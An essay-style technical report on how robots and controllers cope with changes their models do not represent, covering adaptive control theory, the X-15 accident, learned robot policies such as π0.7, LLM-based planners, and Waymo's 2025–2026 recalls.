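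Three days later a drone hovered and did not climb to its planned height. The pilot eventually found that the software still contained an altitude limit from a flight in the continental United States. This change was parametric, since updating one number fixed the problem, but the drone could not detect that the number needed updating. Murphy attributes the oversight to exhaustion and writes that nothing else had changed. That explanation seems incomplete, because the old limit caused trouble only in the new location.

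At Hurricane Michael that October, two squads were mapping overlapping areas with drones, and both drones flew in the overlap at the same time and height. A more experienced squad noticed and broke off its flight. A flight plan that lists only one drone's area, height and route has no variable for a second drone, so changing the plan's settings would not reveal the danger. Murphy's evidence comes from incidents on two deployments she took part in. It shows that such changes occur in groups, but it is not enough to measure how often each one causes errors.

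### How adaptive control works

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own parameters while the machine runs. The common version, model reference adaptive control, works like this:

1. The designers specify how the machine should respond to a command. This description is the reference model.
2. The controller turns each command into a signal to the motors, using an adjustable number called a *gain*.
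3. It measures the difference between the machine's response and the reference model's.
4. It changes the gain in the direction that should reduce the difference, and repeats the cycle.

The arithmetic is simple if we ignore the delay between the signal and the response. Suppose the hospital cart's speed is y = b × u, where u is the signal to the motor and b depends on the load. The controller sets u = k × r, where r is the requested speed and k is the gain. The cart travels at the requested speed if k = 1/b, but the controller does not have the value of b. It can change k at the rate

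dk/dt = γ × r × (r − y) = γ × r² × (1 − b × k)

where γ is a positive number that sets how fast it adapts. If k is too small, the right-hand side is positive and k rises. If k is too large, k falls. When a heavy load reduces b from 1 to 0.8, the gain moves from 1 to 1.25, and the cart regains its speed without any measurement of the load.

This guarantee holds only if the cart moves, nothing except u affects its speed, and b is positive. A parked cart has r = 0, so the gain doesn't change. If a mechanic connects the motor backwards, b is negative, and the same rule increases the gain without limit while the cart accelerates in the wrong direction.

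In the late 1970s, mathematicians proved that several adaptive controllers for machines with delays were stable from any starting point. The designers did not need to know the numbers in the machine's equations, but the proofs assumed that they knew a good deal about the equations' form, including an upper limit on their order, which is roughly the number of separate lags in the machine's response.

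### What Rohrs and colleagues found

No designer knows all the dynamics of a real machine. A drive shaft twists slightly, for example, and a motor mounting vibrates. The designer's model always leaves out such fast effects. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examines what happens when a small disturbance, such as hum from the electricity supply, also enters the measurements.

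Their main example is a machine whose designers model it as a single slow response, although it also has a faster, well-damped vibration. According to the designers' model, any amount of corrective feedback is safe. With the vibration included, the equation that governs stability is

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

where k is the strength of the feedback. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the system is stable only while the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the constant term. Here this means 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17. The simulations started at a safe 0.65.

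A persistent disturbance can push the gain over the limit. The controller changes its gain by adding up the product of a measured signal w and the error e. Suppose the disturbance gives both of them a ripple of the same frequency, so that w contains c sin ωt and e contains a sin(ωt + φ). The product of two such ripples does not average to zero, and the gain follows

k(t) = k(0) + ½ a c cos φ × t + terms that stay bounded

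The middle term keeps growing for as long as the ripple lasts. In one simulation, the machine received a constant command and a ripple of 8 radians per second. Its output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the gain kept drifting until the system became unstable. Halving the disturbance halves both a and c, so the drift takes four times as long but does not stop.

They also found a way the machine could fail more quickly. At about 2.6 cycles per second, its response lagged half a cycle behind the signal, so each correction arrived after the error had reversed and made the error larger.

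The warehouse robot has a similar problem. In both cases, the program keeps adjusting a parameter to remove an error that no value of the parameter can remove. The robot only makes bad predictions as a result, but a controller can shake the machine apart.

Rohrs and colleagues proved that the adaptation mechanism can amplify signals without limit. They argued that this amplification leads to instability, acknowledging that the argument was partly heuristic, and supported it with simulations. They concluded that nobody should trust the existing algorithms in practice. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the analysis in a journal under the same title, and the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion.

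The conclusion was fair for the algorithms of the time. According to a history of the field by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers later developed a series of modifications against such instabilities, and industry now uses adaptive control widely. One common remedy stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than the expected disturbance. Another keeps each parameter within fixed bounds. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use such bounds to solve the problem for machines with linear equations that do not change over time, provided the controller can measure every variable describing the machine's state. In the example above, a bound of 10 would halt the drift short of 17. But designers can choose a good bound only if they know roughly where the danger begins, so they still need to know something about the dynamics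 they left out.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. It was a severe test for a controller because a tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no effect near space. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 raised its gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered the gain if the oscillation grew beyond a preset size. The controller could therefore adjust to thin or dense air without measuring it.

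This worked well for years. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way throughout its range, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. But NASA also recorded that the pilot's own commands could reduce the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose beyond its critical value, which made the aircraft's motions grow.

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace accident that killed crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The accident began with an experiment on the wingtip. The experiment's motor had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, and staff assumed it would be safe everywhere (NASA, 2015). In the thin air at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and disturbed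 the aircraft's electrical system.

Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The arcing began one minute after launch and lasted almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported them. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight, while ground control kept telling him that he looked good. He switched to a separate hand control for the small steering rockets but did not turn off the MH-96, although the procedure required it. Nearly four minutes after launch, he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and within another seventeen seconds the aircraft was breaking up.

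Accounts differ on what the controller contributed. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reconstructed the events from radio transcripts and simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. That loss moved the aircraft's behaviour far from what the MH-96 was designed for, and changing the gain could not compensate. Their simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin.

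Barshi and colleagues had telemetry from the flight and put more weight on the people and the instruments. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other one. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. In their account, the MH-96 adaptive controller did not start the accident, but it caused the final oscillation, which removed the last chance of recovery and produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the controller off. This account is the more convincing because it rests on flight data.

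Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre in simulation despite the same fault. Their model has a parameter for the loss of effect in each control surface, so it could represent the fault as a change in parameter values, which the MH-96 could not do. The result is good evidence that a richer model helps, but it does not support their claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. They simulated one assumed fault and left out the misread instrument and the reassuring messages from the ground.

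Later engineers relied less on adaptation. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA kept a controller with fixed gains and added an adaptive component that raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its path and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested this software on a jet aircraft over more than a hundred simulated rocket trajectories.

### A six-legged robot that learned to limp

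Damage can change a robot more drastically than a heavy load does. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published in 2015, worked with a six-legged walking robot that could recover from injuries nobody had described to it. The method has a long stage before deployment and a short one afterwards:

1. The designers choose how to describe a gait, here by the share of time each leg touches the ground, and how to score it, here by speed.
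2. A computer simulates millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and keeps the fastest one it finds of each type. With five levels for each of six legs there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types, and the finished repertoire contained about 13,000 gaits.
3. When the real robot's speed drops, it tries a gait from the repertoire that promises to be fast or that differs from those already tested.
4. It measures the actual speed and revises its predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
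5. It stops when a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

In separate tests, the researchers shortened one of the robot's legs, cut the power to one, removed one and removed two. An ordinary hand-designed gait then moved the robot at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. With the new method, the robot typically found a gait of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, after a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. Without the repertoire, a standard search method working directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait found none that worked.

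These results show that a robot can sometimes adapt to a change its model cannot express. The robot's program had no variable for a missing leg, but the robot recovered because the damage affected its speed, which it measured, and because its repertoire happened to contain gaits that hardly used that leg. So a program does not always have to represent the cause of a problem, as long as it already contains a good response and can detect when it works.

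The "unforeseen circumstances" that Cully and colleagues mention were only partly unforeseen. The designers did not list the injuries, but they chose how to describe gaits and measure success, and the method would not change either choice if the mission changed from walking fast to walking quietly. The robot also has to survive its failed trials. A small walker can stumble eight times in a laboratory, but a hospital cart cannot test different ways of going down a staircase if each failure means a fall.

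Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of the original team, and his colleagues later relaxed some of these requirements with a version that keeps learning while the robot continues towards its destination, so nobody has to carry it back to the start after each trial. Researchers are still looking for better ways to search. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), for example, applies evolutionary methods to the same problem. But even a fast search among gaits does not add a new factor to the robot's model.

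### Whether a robot can learn a missing variable

The argument against adaptation is sound for a fixed model. If two situations have the same input x but different outcomes, the model must make the same prediction for both, so at least one prediction will be off by at least half the difference between the outcomes. The warehouse robot's 50-second error is exactly this minimum. A more flexible formula, such as a large neural network, does not help if its inputs are the same in both directions.

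Defenders of learning robots can reply that a program may also revise its list of factors. The warehouse robot probably records its heading, even if its travel-time model ignores it. A program could test whether each recorded quantity accounts for the errors, and add heading to the model. Without any record of heading, the robot could still use its memory of past trips. If it goes back and forth, it can learn that a slow trip follows a fast one, and use that pattern in place of heading.

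Planning traditionally depended on descriptions that engineers wrote beforehand, but some robots already build parts of these descriptions themselves. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a Brown University dissertation, describes one system that constructs a map for each spoken instruction, marking the objects and places the instruction refers to. Another learns skills that predict their own effects, such as whether an object will be in the gripper, so that a planner can check progress and replan. Quartey also lists recognising that a description is insufficient as one of the steps towards robots that keep working for long periods.

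The reply refutes the general claim that robots can never go beyond their original variables. But a program that tests recorded quantities still works within a larger model, made up of everything it records and all the ways it can combine those records. If the hospital cart's records are the same on wet and dry floors, no analysis of them will produce a variable for water. The limit now depends on the designers' choice of sensors, memory and methods of combination, rather than their choice of factors. This limit is much wider, though the Dreyfus brothers would say that somebody still set it in advance.

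### The signal that a variable is missing

After a parametric change, the robot's errors shrink as it gathers new data, but after a structural change they stay large however well it has estimated its parameters. Errors that follow a pattern and remain above the ordinary variation after re-estimation are therefore the signal to look for a new variable.

Suppose the warehouse robot's trip times used to vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, or a variance of 25. After the one-way rule, the best single speed leaves a variance of 50² + 25 = 2,525. If the program separates the trips by heading, the variance within each group is 25 again. Heading therefore accounts for 99% of the remaining variance, which is a strong reason to include it.

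The program has to guard against coincidence, because if it tests twenty irrelevant quantities, each with a 5% chance of appearing to matter, it will find one false explanation on average. It can check a candidate on new trips or run an experiment, such as driving the same route in both directions at the same time of day. If no recorded quantity accounts for the error, the trips may have become more random, or the missing factor may be something the robot cannot sense. Until somebody finds out which, the robot can at least predict "50 to 150 seconds" instead of 100 and report the problem to its operator.

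A controller can show similar signs. In the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the gain kept drifting although the error had stopped shrinking. A gain that stays at its bound would also deserve attention, though the cause may be harmless. The MH-96, for example, reached its maximum gain at high altitude because the air was so thin.

All of these signals depend on an error that the robot can measure. Converting ward 6 into an isolation ward produces no such error, because the cart's travel times stay the same, its drawer opens as usual and every medicine arrives. Somebody has to update the cart with the hospital's new requirements.

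## Whether learned robot policies escape the limits

A porter who saw an isolation notice on the door of ward 6 would work out that he shouldn't go straight from there to the children's ward, because he knows what isolation is for. The hospital cart can't do this without new software, because its designers gave it a fixed list of factors and contamination isn't on the list. But many current robots have no such list. Engineers train them on huge collections of recordings, pictures and text, some of which presumably deal with infection. If these robots can use that material when they act, the limits described so far may apply only to an older kind of machine.

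### From camera images to motor commands

The usual design is the *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns images and an instruction into movements, like those in the SAFE experiments. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with its RT-2 model. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes an early test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot recordings from which the model had learned the movement. The model had learned to connect her name with her face from internet data.

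Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model of this kind with about 5 billion parameters. It works like this:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with up to six earlier frames taken a second apart. It also receives the joint positions and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".
2. A vision-language model, which had already learned from pictures and text before it saw any robot data, turns all this into internal values.
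3. A smaller network turns those values into a *chunk* of 50 movement commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then computes a new chunk from fresh images. At 50 commands a second, this happens every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.
5. A simple conventional controller drives each joint towards its commanded position.

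Nobody writes rules for peeling. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, which means maximising the average over the data of

log π_θ(a | o, c)

where a is a recorded chunk of movements, o the recent sensor readings and c the instruction and other context.

This formula has no term for success. If the recordings include a robot dropping a plate, training makes the robot more likely to drop plates. Engineers often discard poor recordings for this reason, but Ai and colleagues kept them and added labels for speed, for quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and for mistakes. The finished robot's instructions always include "quality 5" and "no mistake". In laundry folding, models trained with labels kept improving as the team added poorer recordings, while models trained without them could get worse.

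### Unfamiliar rooms, robots and tasks

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, released an earlier model, π0.5, in April 2025 and claimed "open-world generalization" for it. A year later Ai and colleagues compared π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The robots had to put things away, use furniture and clean up spills in 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions. π0.7 followed a clearly larger share of the instructions than either older model.

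When a job takes several instructions, the share of instructions a robot follows correctly is higher than the share of jobs it finishes. If a robot follows each instruction correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets through six in a row only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time.

A second test changed the robot instead of the room. The team had recorded laundry folding mainly on small, light arms and had no folding data from the UR5e, a longer and heavier industrial arm. With a pair of UR5e arms, π0.7 folded a shirt in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, whereas human operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper.

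Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They had never folded a shirt with these arms either, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. They made 30 attempts in total, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%, and the robot could be somewhat better or worse than they are. The arms are also awkward to control remotely, so the result does not show that the robot matches a person folding a shirt by hand.

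π0.7 could also do some short jobs for which the team had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. Longer new jobs needed a coach. The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when somebody simply asked it to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps, from "pick up the sweet potato" to "open the air fryer".

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60 and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. These figures come from the company that sells the model, but the unflattering gap between them makes them easier to believe. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time on a task it was never trained on can do far more than a hand-written program could, but it would still fail at three deliveries in ten.

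### Assumptions that move into the training data

Learned policies do seem to remove some assumptions. A programmed arm needs the shirt in a known place, and somebody has to rewrite its program for a new arm. π0.7 needs neither a known position nor a rewritten program, at least for the shirts and arms in the test. This progress is recent. When the team took tasks recorded on large arms and tried them on smaller ones, π0.5 did very badly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well.

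Other assumptions come from the training recordings instead of the program, and they are harder to find there. If a robot always does the same thing in a certain scene during training, the trained model often ignores the instruction and repeats the habit. The recordings for π0.7 showed robots clearing tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the team asked for the opposite, the older models struggled, because they had in effect learned to assume that dishes go in the tub. Nobody had written this assumption down, so it was tacit, like the cart's dependence on open glass doors.

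π0.7 did much better on the reversed task. It also moved food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite trip, but for this it needed help from a second network that draws pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These two tests show that a better model can break a habit that its developers have identified. They can't show how many other habits the recordings contain.

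A learned policy can also depend on assumptions about how an instruction is worded. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes one of the researchers on an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task, the rate rose to 95%. She blamed the team, not the robot, which is partly fair. But an operator in a hospital will not know which of two reasonable phrasings works, and the robot gave the researchers no warning that their first one was wrong.

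Changes to the scene can hurt performance similarly. In the SAFECAST tests, π0, the oldest model in this family, seems to have failed more than half the time.

Designers therefore still set limits in advance, through their choice of cameras, recordings and labels. The choice of recordings seems to matter a great deal. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse than the second on new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

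### Planners that check the work

A vision-language-action model is good at controlling a robot's next second of movement. In their survey of the field, *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that such models alone cannot reliably keep track of a long task, change the plan when the surroundings change or recover from failures. Some newer models, including Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, build reasoning about the task into the model that moves the robot. Another approach puts a separate planner in charge. The planner is usually a general-purpose model of the kind that powers chatbots, and it calls the robot's abilities as tools.

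Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboHarn-Evo*, built a system of this type for a robot arm:

1. The planner receives images and a record of progress. It chooses the next subtask and a condition for calling it complete, for example that the cover is over the red block.
2. It chooses a tool, which is to grasp, place or touch something, and decides where on the object to use it.
3. Separate software computes the movement and carries it out.
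4. The system checks whether the movement had its intended effect and, separately, whether the subtask is complete. A gripper may pick up the cover perfectly well and then let go of it beside the block.
5. If the subtask is incomplete, the planner chooses again on the basis of the new situation.

Shakey's monitor did something similar in the early 1970s, but it could check only facts that engineers had put into its model. Here the planner generates the completion condition while it runs.

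The system also keeps notes. After each attempt, a model turns the record into short entries about which subtask to do when, and how to handle an object. Later attempts add evidence for or against an entry, and the system revises or drops the ones that fail. Bao and colleagues tested the planner with and without these notes on six simulated tasks, such as swapping blocks, with 20 attempts at each task:

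| Model used as planner | Successes without notes | Successes with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23 of 120 (19.2%) | 50 of 120 (41.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 of 120 (58.3%) | 99 of 120 (82.5%) |
| GPT-6 | 87 of 120 (72.5%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |

The same comparison gives π0.5 an average of only 10.5%. That figure is less reliable because some of the rates behind it, such as 13% and 24%, can't come from 20 attempts and presumably come from a different set of trials. The planner also had ready-made software for computing its movements, which π0.5 did not. The comparison with and without notes is fairer because only the notes changed.

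The system succeeded less often outside simulation. It completed 41.7% of its real-world attempts with notes from simulated tasks, and 62.5% after adding notes from real attempts.

Success rates are even lower on harder tests. Qin, Wu and colleagues tested models on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that nobody had trained for these tasks, succeeded 22.48% of the time on average. The best robot policy in their comparison averaged 19.34%, and π0.5 averaged 6.91%. Astra's lead over policies trained on robot data supports the idea that general knowledge helps, but it still failed more than three times in four.

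Planners are also slow and take a lot of computing power to run. This matters little while a block sits on a table. But if a child reaches across a chessboard, the arm has to stop long before a large model can produce a new plan, so a faster, simpler system still has to stop it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that slow planning and fast correction can work side by side if their outputs stay consistent.

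### Cummings's case against machine learning

Before most of these systems existed, the engineer Mary Cummings argued that learning from data would not be enough. Her 2021 paper *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. *Bottom-up* reasoning builds a picture of the world from what the senses deliver, while *top-down* reasoning uses expectations to fill in what is missing. For example, when snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the uncovered part and infers the rest.

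She arranges driving tasks on a scale of increasing uncertainty. Staying in lane is a *skill*, and stopping at a stop sign follows a *rule*. A driver needs *knowledge* to recognise a stop sign behind branches, and *expertise* to cope with several contradictory signs. In her view, machine learning does well at the bottom of the scale but fundamentally lacks the top-down reasoning that the upper levels require.

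Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that met a lorry backing up slowly to get more room. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, so the two collided. Cummings thought that making alternative plans, "even simple ones", would stay beyond machine learning "at least for the foreseeable future".

That forecast has not held up. RT-2 combined a face that was not in its robot data with a movement it had learned, and Bao's planner makes a new plan when a block ends up in the wrong place. On simple tasks, these systems do the job the psychologist described, though it may be debatable whether this is top-down reasoning in her sense.

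She also attacked answering every failure with more data, which she called "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". She would be right if each recording repaired only the failure it showed, because the list of possible failures is endless. But the test with the most varied fifth of the data suggests that varied recordings also help with tasks they do not contain, which favors the optimists on this point.

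Her doubts about safety have held up better. She wrote about cars and medicine, where a mistake can kill and success rates of 60 to 80% would be far too low. She also warned that companies should not offer demonstrations in place of tests. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, a sympathetic introduction to these models, similarly advises strong skepticism about recent demonstrations and describes the abilities of robot AI as still "very limited", though it adds that this could change very quickly. One company that folds laundry with models from Physical Intelligence measures its progress partly by the interventions of its remote staff, so people evidently still have to step in.

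### Exceptions that no pattern predicts

Varied data help a robot when new situations follow the same patterns as old ones, but exceptions break those patterns. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) tested both cases in a simulation small enough to analyze in detail.

The robot resembled a little truck crane and received commands consisting of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "watch magenta pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes give 180 commands. The robots trained on only 60 of these. They learned by trial and error, with rewards for carrying out the command and for actions that taught them something new. After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots succeeded on average in 85.1% of their attempts at the other 120 commands.

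With a smaller vocabulary of 48 commands, the robots again trained on a third but scored only 29% on the rest. A richer set of examples seems to have led the robots to learn what each word means instead of memorising whole commands.

In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. When the robot heard "watch magenta pillar", it had to go near the green pole, and "be near green pole" meant that it had to watch the magenta pillar. The swap seems to have applied from the start of training. The ten robots finished with these average success rates:

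| Commands | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commands used in training | 83% |
| Ordinary commands not used in training | 74% |
| The two swapped commands | 51% |

Scores on the swapped commands ranged from 5% for the worst robot to 90% for the best. Nine of the ten robots did fairly well on the exceptions at first, got worse and then recovered. When the researchers examined the internal values of one robot halfway through training, they found "watch magenta pillar" grouped with the other watching commands. The robot had learned the general pattern and applied it to an exception, much as a child who has been saying "went" may start to say "goed".

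This was a toy world with one pair of exceptions and robots far simpler than π0.7, so the 51% can't be used to predict how a commercial machine would perform. But the reason exceptions are hard to learn applies more generally. A learner that has worked out what each word means has about 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 things to learn instead of 6 × 6 × 5 = 180. It can work out an ordinary command it has never heard because other commands contain the same verb, colour and shape. Those other commands contain no information about a swap, and the better the robot has learned their pattern, the more strongly it will favour the wrong answer. Every true exception therefore has to be in the training data, or the robot has to get it from somewhere else.

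A robot with a language model may handle isolation wards, wet floors and grieving families even if its designers never thought of them, because people have written a great deal about all three. Learning should make surprises of this kind rarer. It doesn't help with local exceptions that nobody has posted online, such as ward 3 taking its night deliveries through the side door because the front one wakes a particular patient. The robot is as unprepared for these as the programmed cart was, and if it has strong general expectations, it may go to the front door with more confidence.

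Exceptions also become harder to list. An engineer can search the programmed cart's code and find that it has no handler for water, but a learned policy has no separate handlers to search for. Ai and colleagues admit that they often can't tell which tasks are new to π0.7, because their data may contain something similar under another label. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since they want the model to recombine old skills. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the robot to do a task such as toasting a bagel, but someone who has to certify the robot can learn what it will do about water only by testing it. The hospital can still log unusual events and count the kinds that have occurred only once, because the estimate based on that count doesn't depend on how the robot works.

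### Whether a deployed robot changes

A robot that learned its job usually isn't still learning, though people tend to assume it is. Gao and colleagues distinguish changes in a robot's estimate of its situation from changes in its parameters. While the robot works, new observations change the estimate and so its next action. The parameters change only in training, and the developers should then test the new version before they release it. π0.7 can look back over about six seconds of images, but if a new one-way rule makes it fail on Monday, the model will be the same on Tuesday. It may therefore adjust less to a lasting concept shift than a simple adaptive controller would.

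Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October through which customers upload their own recordings, train the latest model further and run the result on their robots. This takes less data than training from scratch, but somebody has to notice that the robot needs it. Coaching takes less work and requires no new recordings of movements, but it still involves retraining. The team used records of people talking π0.7 through new kitchen tasks to train a model that gives the same kind of step-by-step instructions. The robot then did about as well with that model as with a human coach.

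Bao's system is the clearest case of a robot that improves while its models stay fixed. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, its success rate on arrangements it had not practised rose from 48.3% to 75.0% after 80 practice attempts. With GPT-6, the rate rose from 70.0% to 88.3%. The researchers also gave the system starting notes that included 12 wrong ones and 24 right ones. With GPT-6, it repaired or switched off 11 of the wrong notes and kept 23 of the right ones, though GPT-6 also judged what counted as right.

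So a robot can now change without retraining, but the contents of its notes are still limited. The designers fixed the form of the notes and the three basic operations, and the system learns from effects it can see, such as a cover in the wrong place. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot washing a cup, which may carry out every movement correctly and still have no evidence that the cup is clean unless somebody gives it a way to observe cleanliness. Contamination on the hospital cart presents the same problem because it leaves no visible failure for the system to record.

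An operator could supply what is missing, and a planner that understands language makes this easier. One sentence telling it that nothing from ward 6 may go to the children's ward adds a factor its designers never considered. But given the air fryer example, the hospital would be wise to watch many trips before relying on that instruction. It could also have an engineer block the route in the cart's map. This is cruder, because it stops the cart even after somebody has disinfected it, but it doesn't depend on how an instruction is worded.

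## What driverless taxis met in 2025 and 2026

The hospital cart is a made-up example, but driverless taxis have left a large public record of how robots cope with streets that weren't designed for them. Most of it concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By November 2026, Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas and provided over half a million trips a week, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

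A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The process is called a recall, although Waymo's cars usually stay in service and receive new software. The reports are the best public evidence of what the cars detected and how they responded, but Waymo wrote them, and they contain little technical detail.

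### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove past them too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars, gives Waymo's explanation. The software made a car yield to a stopped school bus, but it also made a car move on when the car was holding up a priority vehicle, and that category included school buses. These features had worked together without this problem until August, when Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. The new version sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

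Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Its engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why its cars were passing buses this way more often. By 17 November every affected car had new software that prioritized waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The cars had detected the buses, and the designers had written code to handle them. The failure was probably a false inherited assumption, because the older feature relied on predictions that the new version no longer supplied. It could also count as an unhandled combination, as with the cart that drives back and forth between a broken lift and a closed ramp.

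Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the repair. The Austin school district reported 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update. But on 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus, consulted a remote helper and drove past after the helper gave the wrong answer. The NTSB is investigating this case and another from two days later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another illegal passing on 25 March.

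In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the repair was almost a year, with a growing fleet, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if it made them rarer. The lack of citations is also weak evidence that the passings stopped, since police don't see every one and schools close for the summer. But the later cases show that correcting one cause was not enough, and in the January case a person made the decisive error.

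### Water that the car detected

In San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on roads with higher speed limits.

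Unlike the hospital cart, the taxi had detected the water, but its handler chose the wrong response. The case also shows a weakness in Marron and colleagues' rule of slowing down when in doubt, because slowing down gives the robot more time but doesn't ensure that it stops.

This was an exception with an inadequate handler, though the handler may have relied on a false assumption that a slow car can get through most water. Waymo did not explain why the software kept the car going instead of stopping it. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, and a car that stopped for every puddle would stop often.

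On the same day, Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This resembles blocking the cart's route from the isolation ward. In May Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That suggests the first restrictions didn't cover enough. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

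### Many cars in trouble at once

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these figures are less reliable than those in the recall reports.

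A single dark traffic light is a familiar exception, which California drivers are supposed to treat as an all-way stop. A citywide power cut can also overload the remote staff whom Waymo's cars can ask for help when a situation is ambiguous. This help works well as long as the requests come at different times. Suppose 600 cars each need help once every four hours, and each request takes a helper one minute. That makes 150 requests an hour, and 20 helpers could handle 1,200. But if all 600 cars ask at once, the last one waits half an hour. By then the first cars may have reached another dark light and rejoined the queue.

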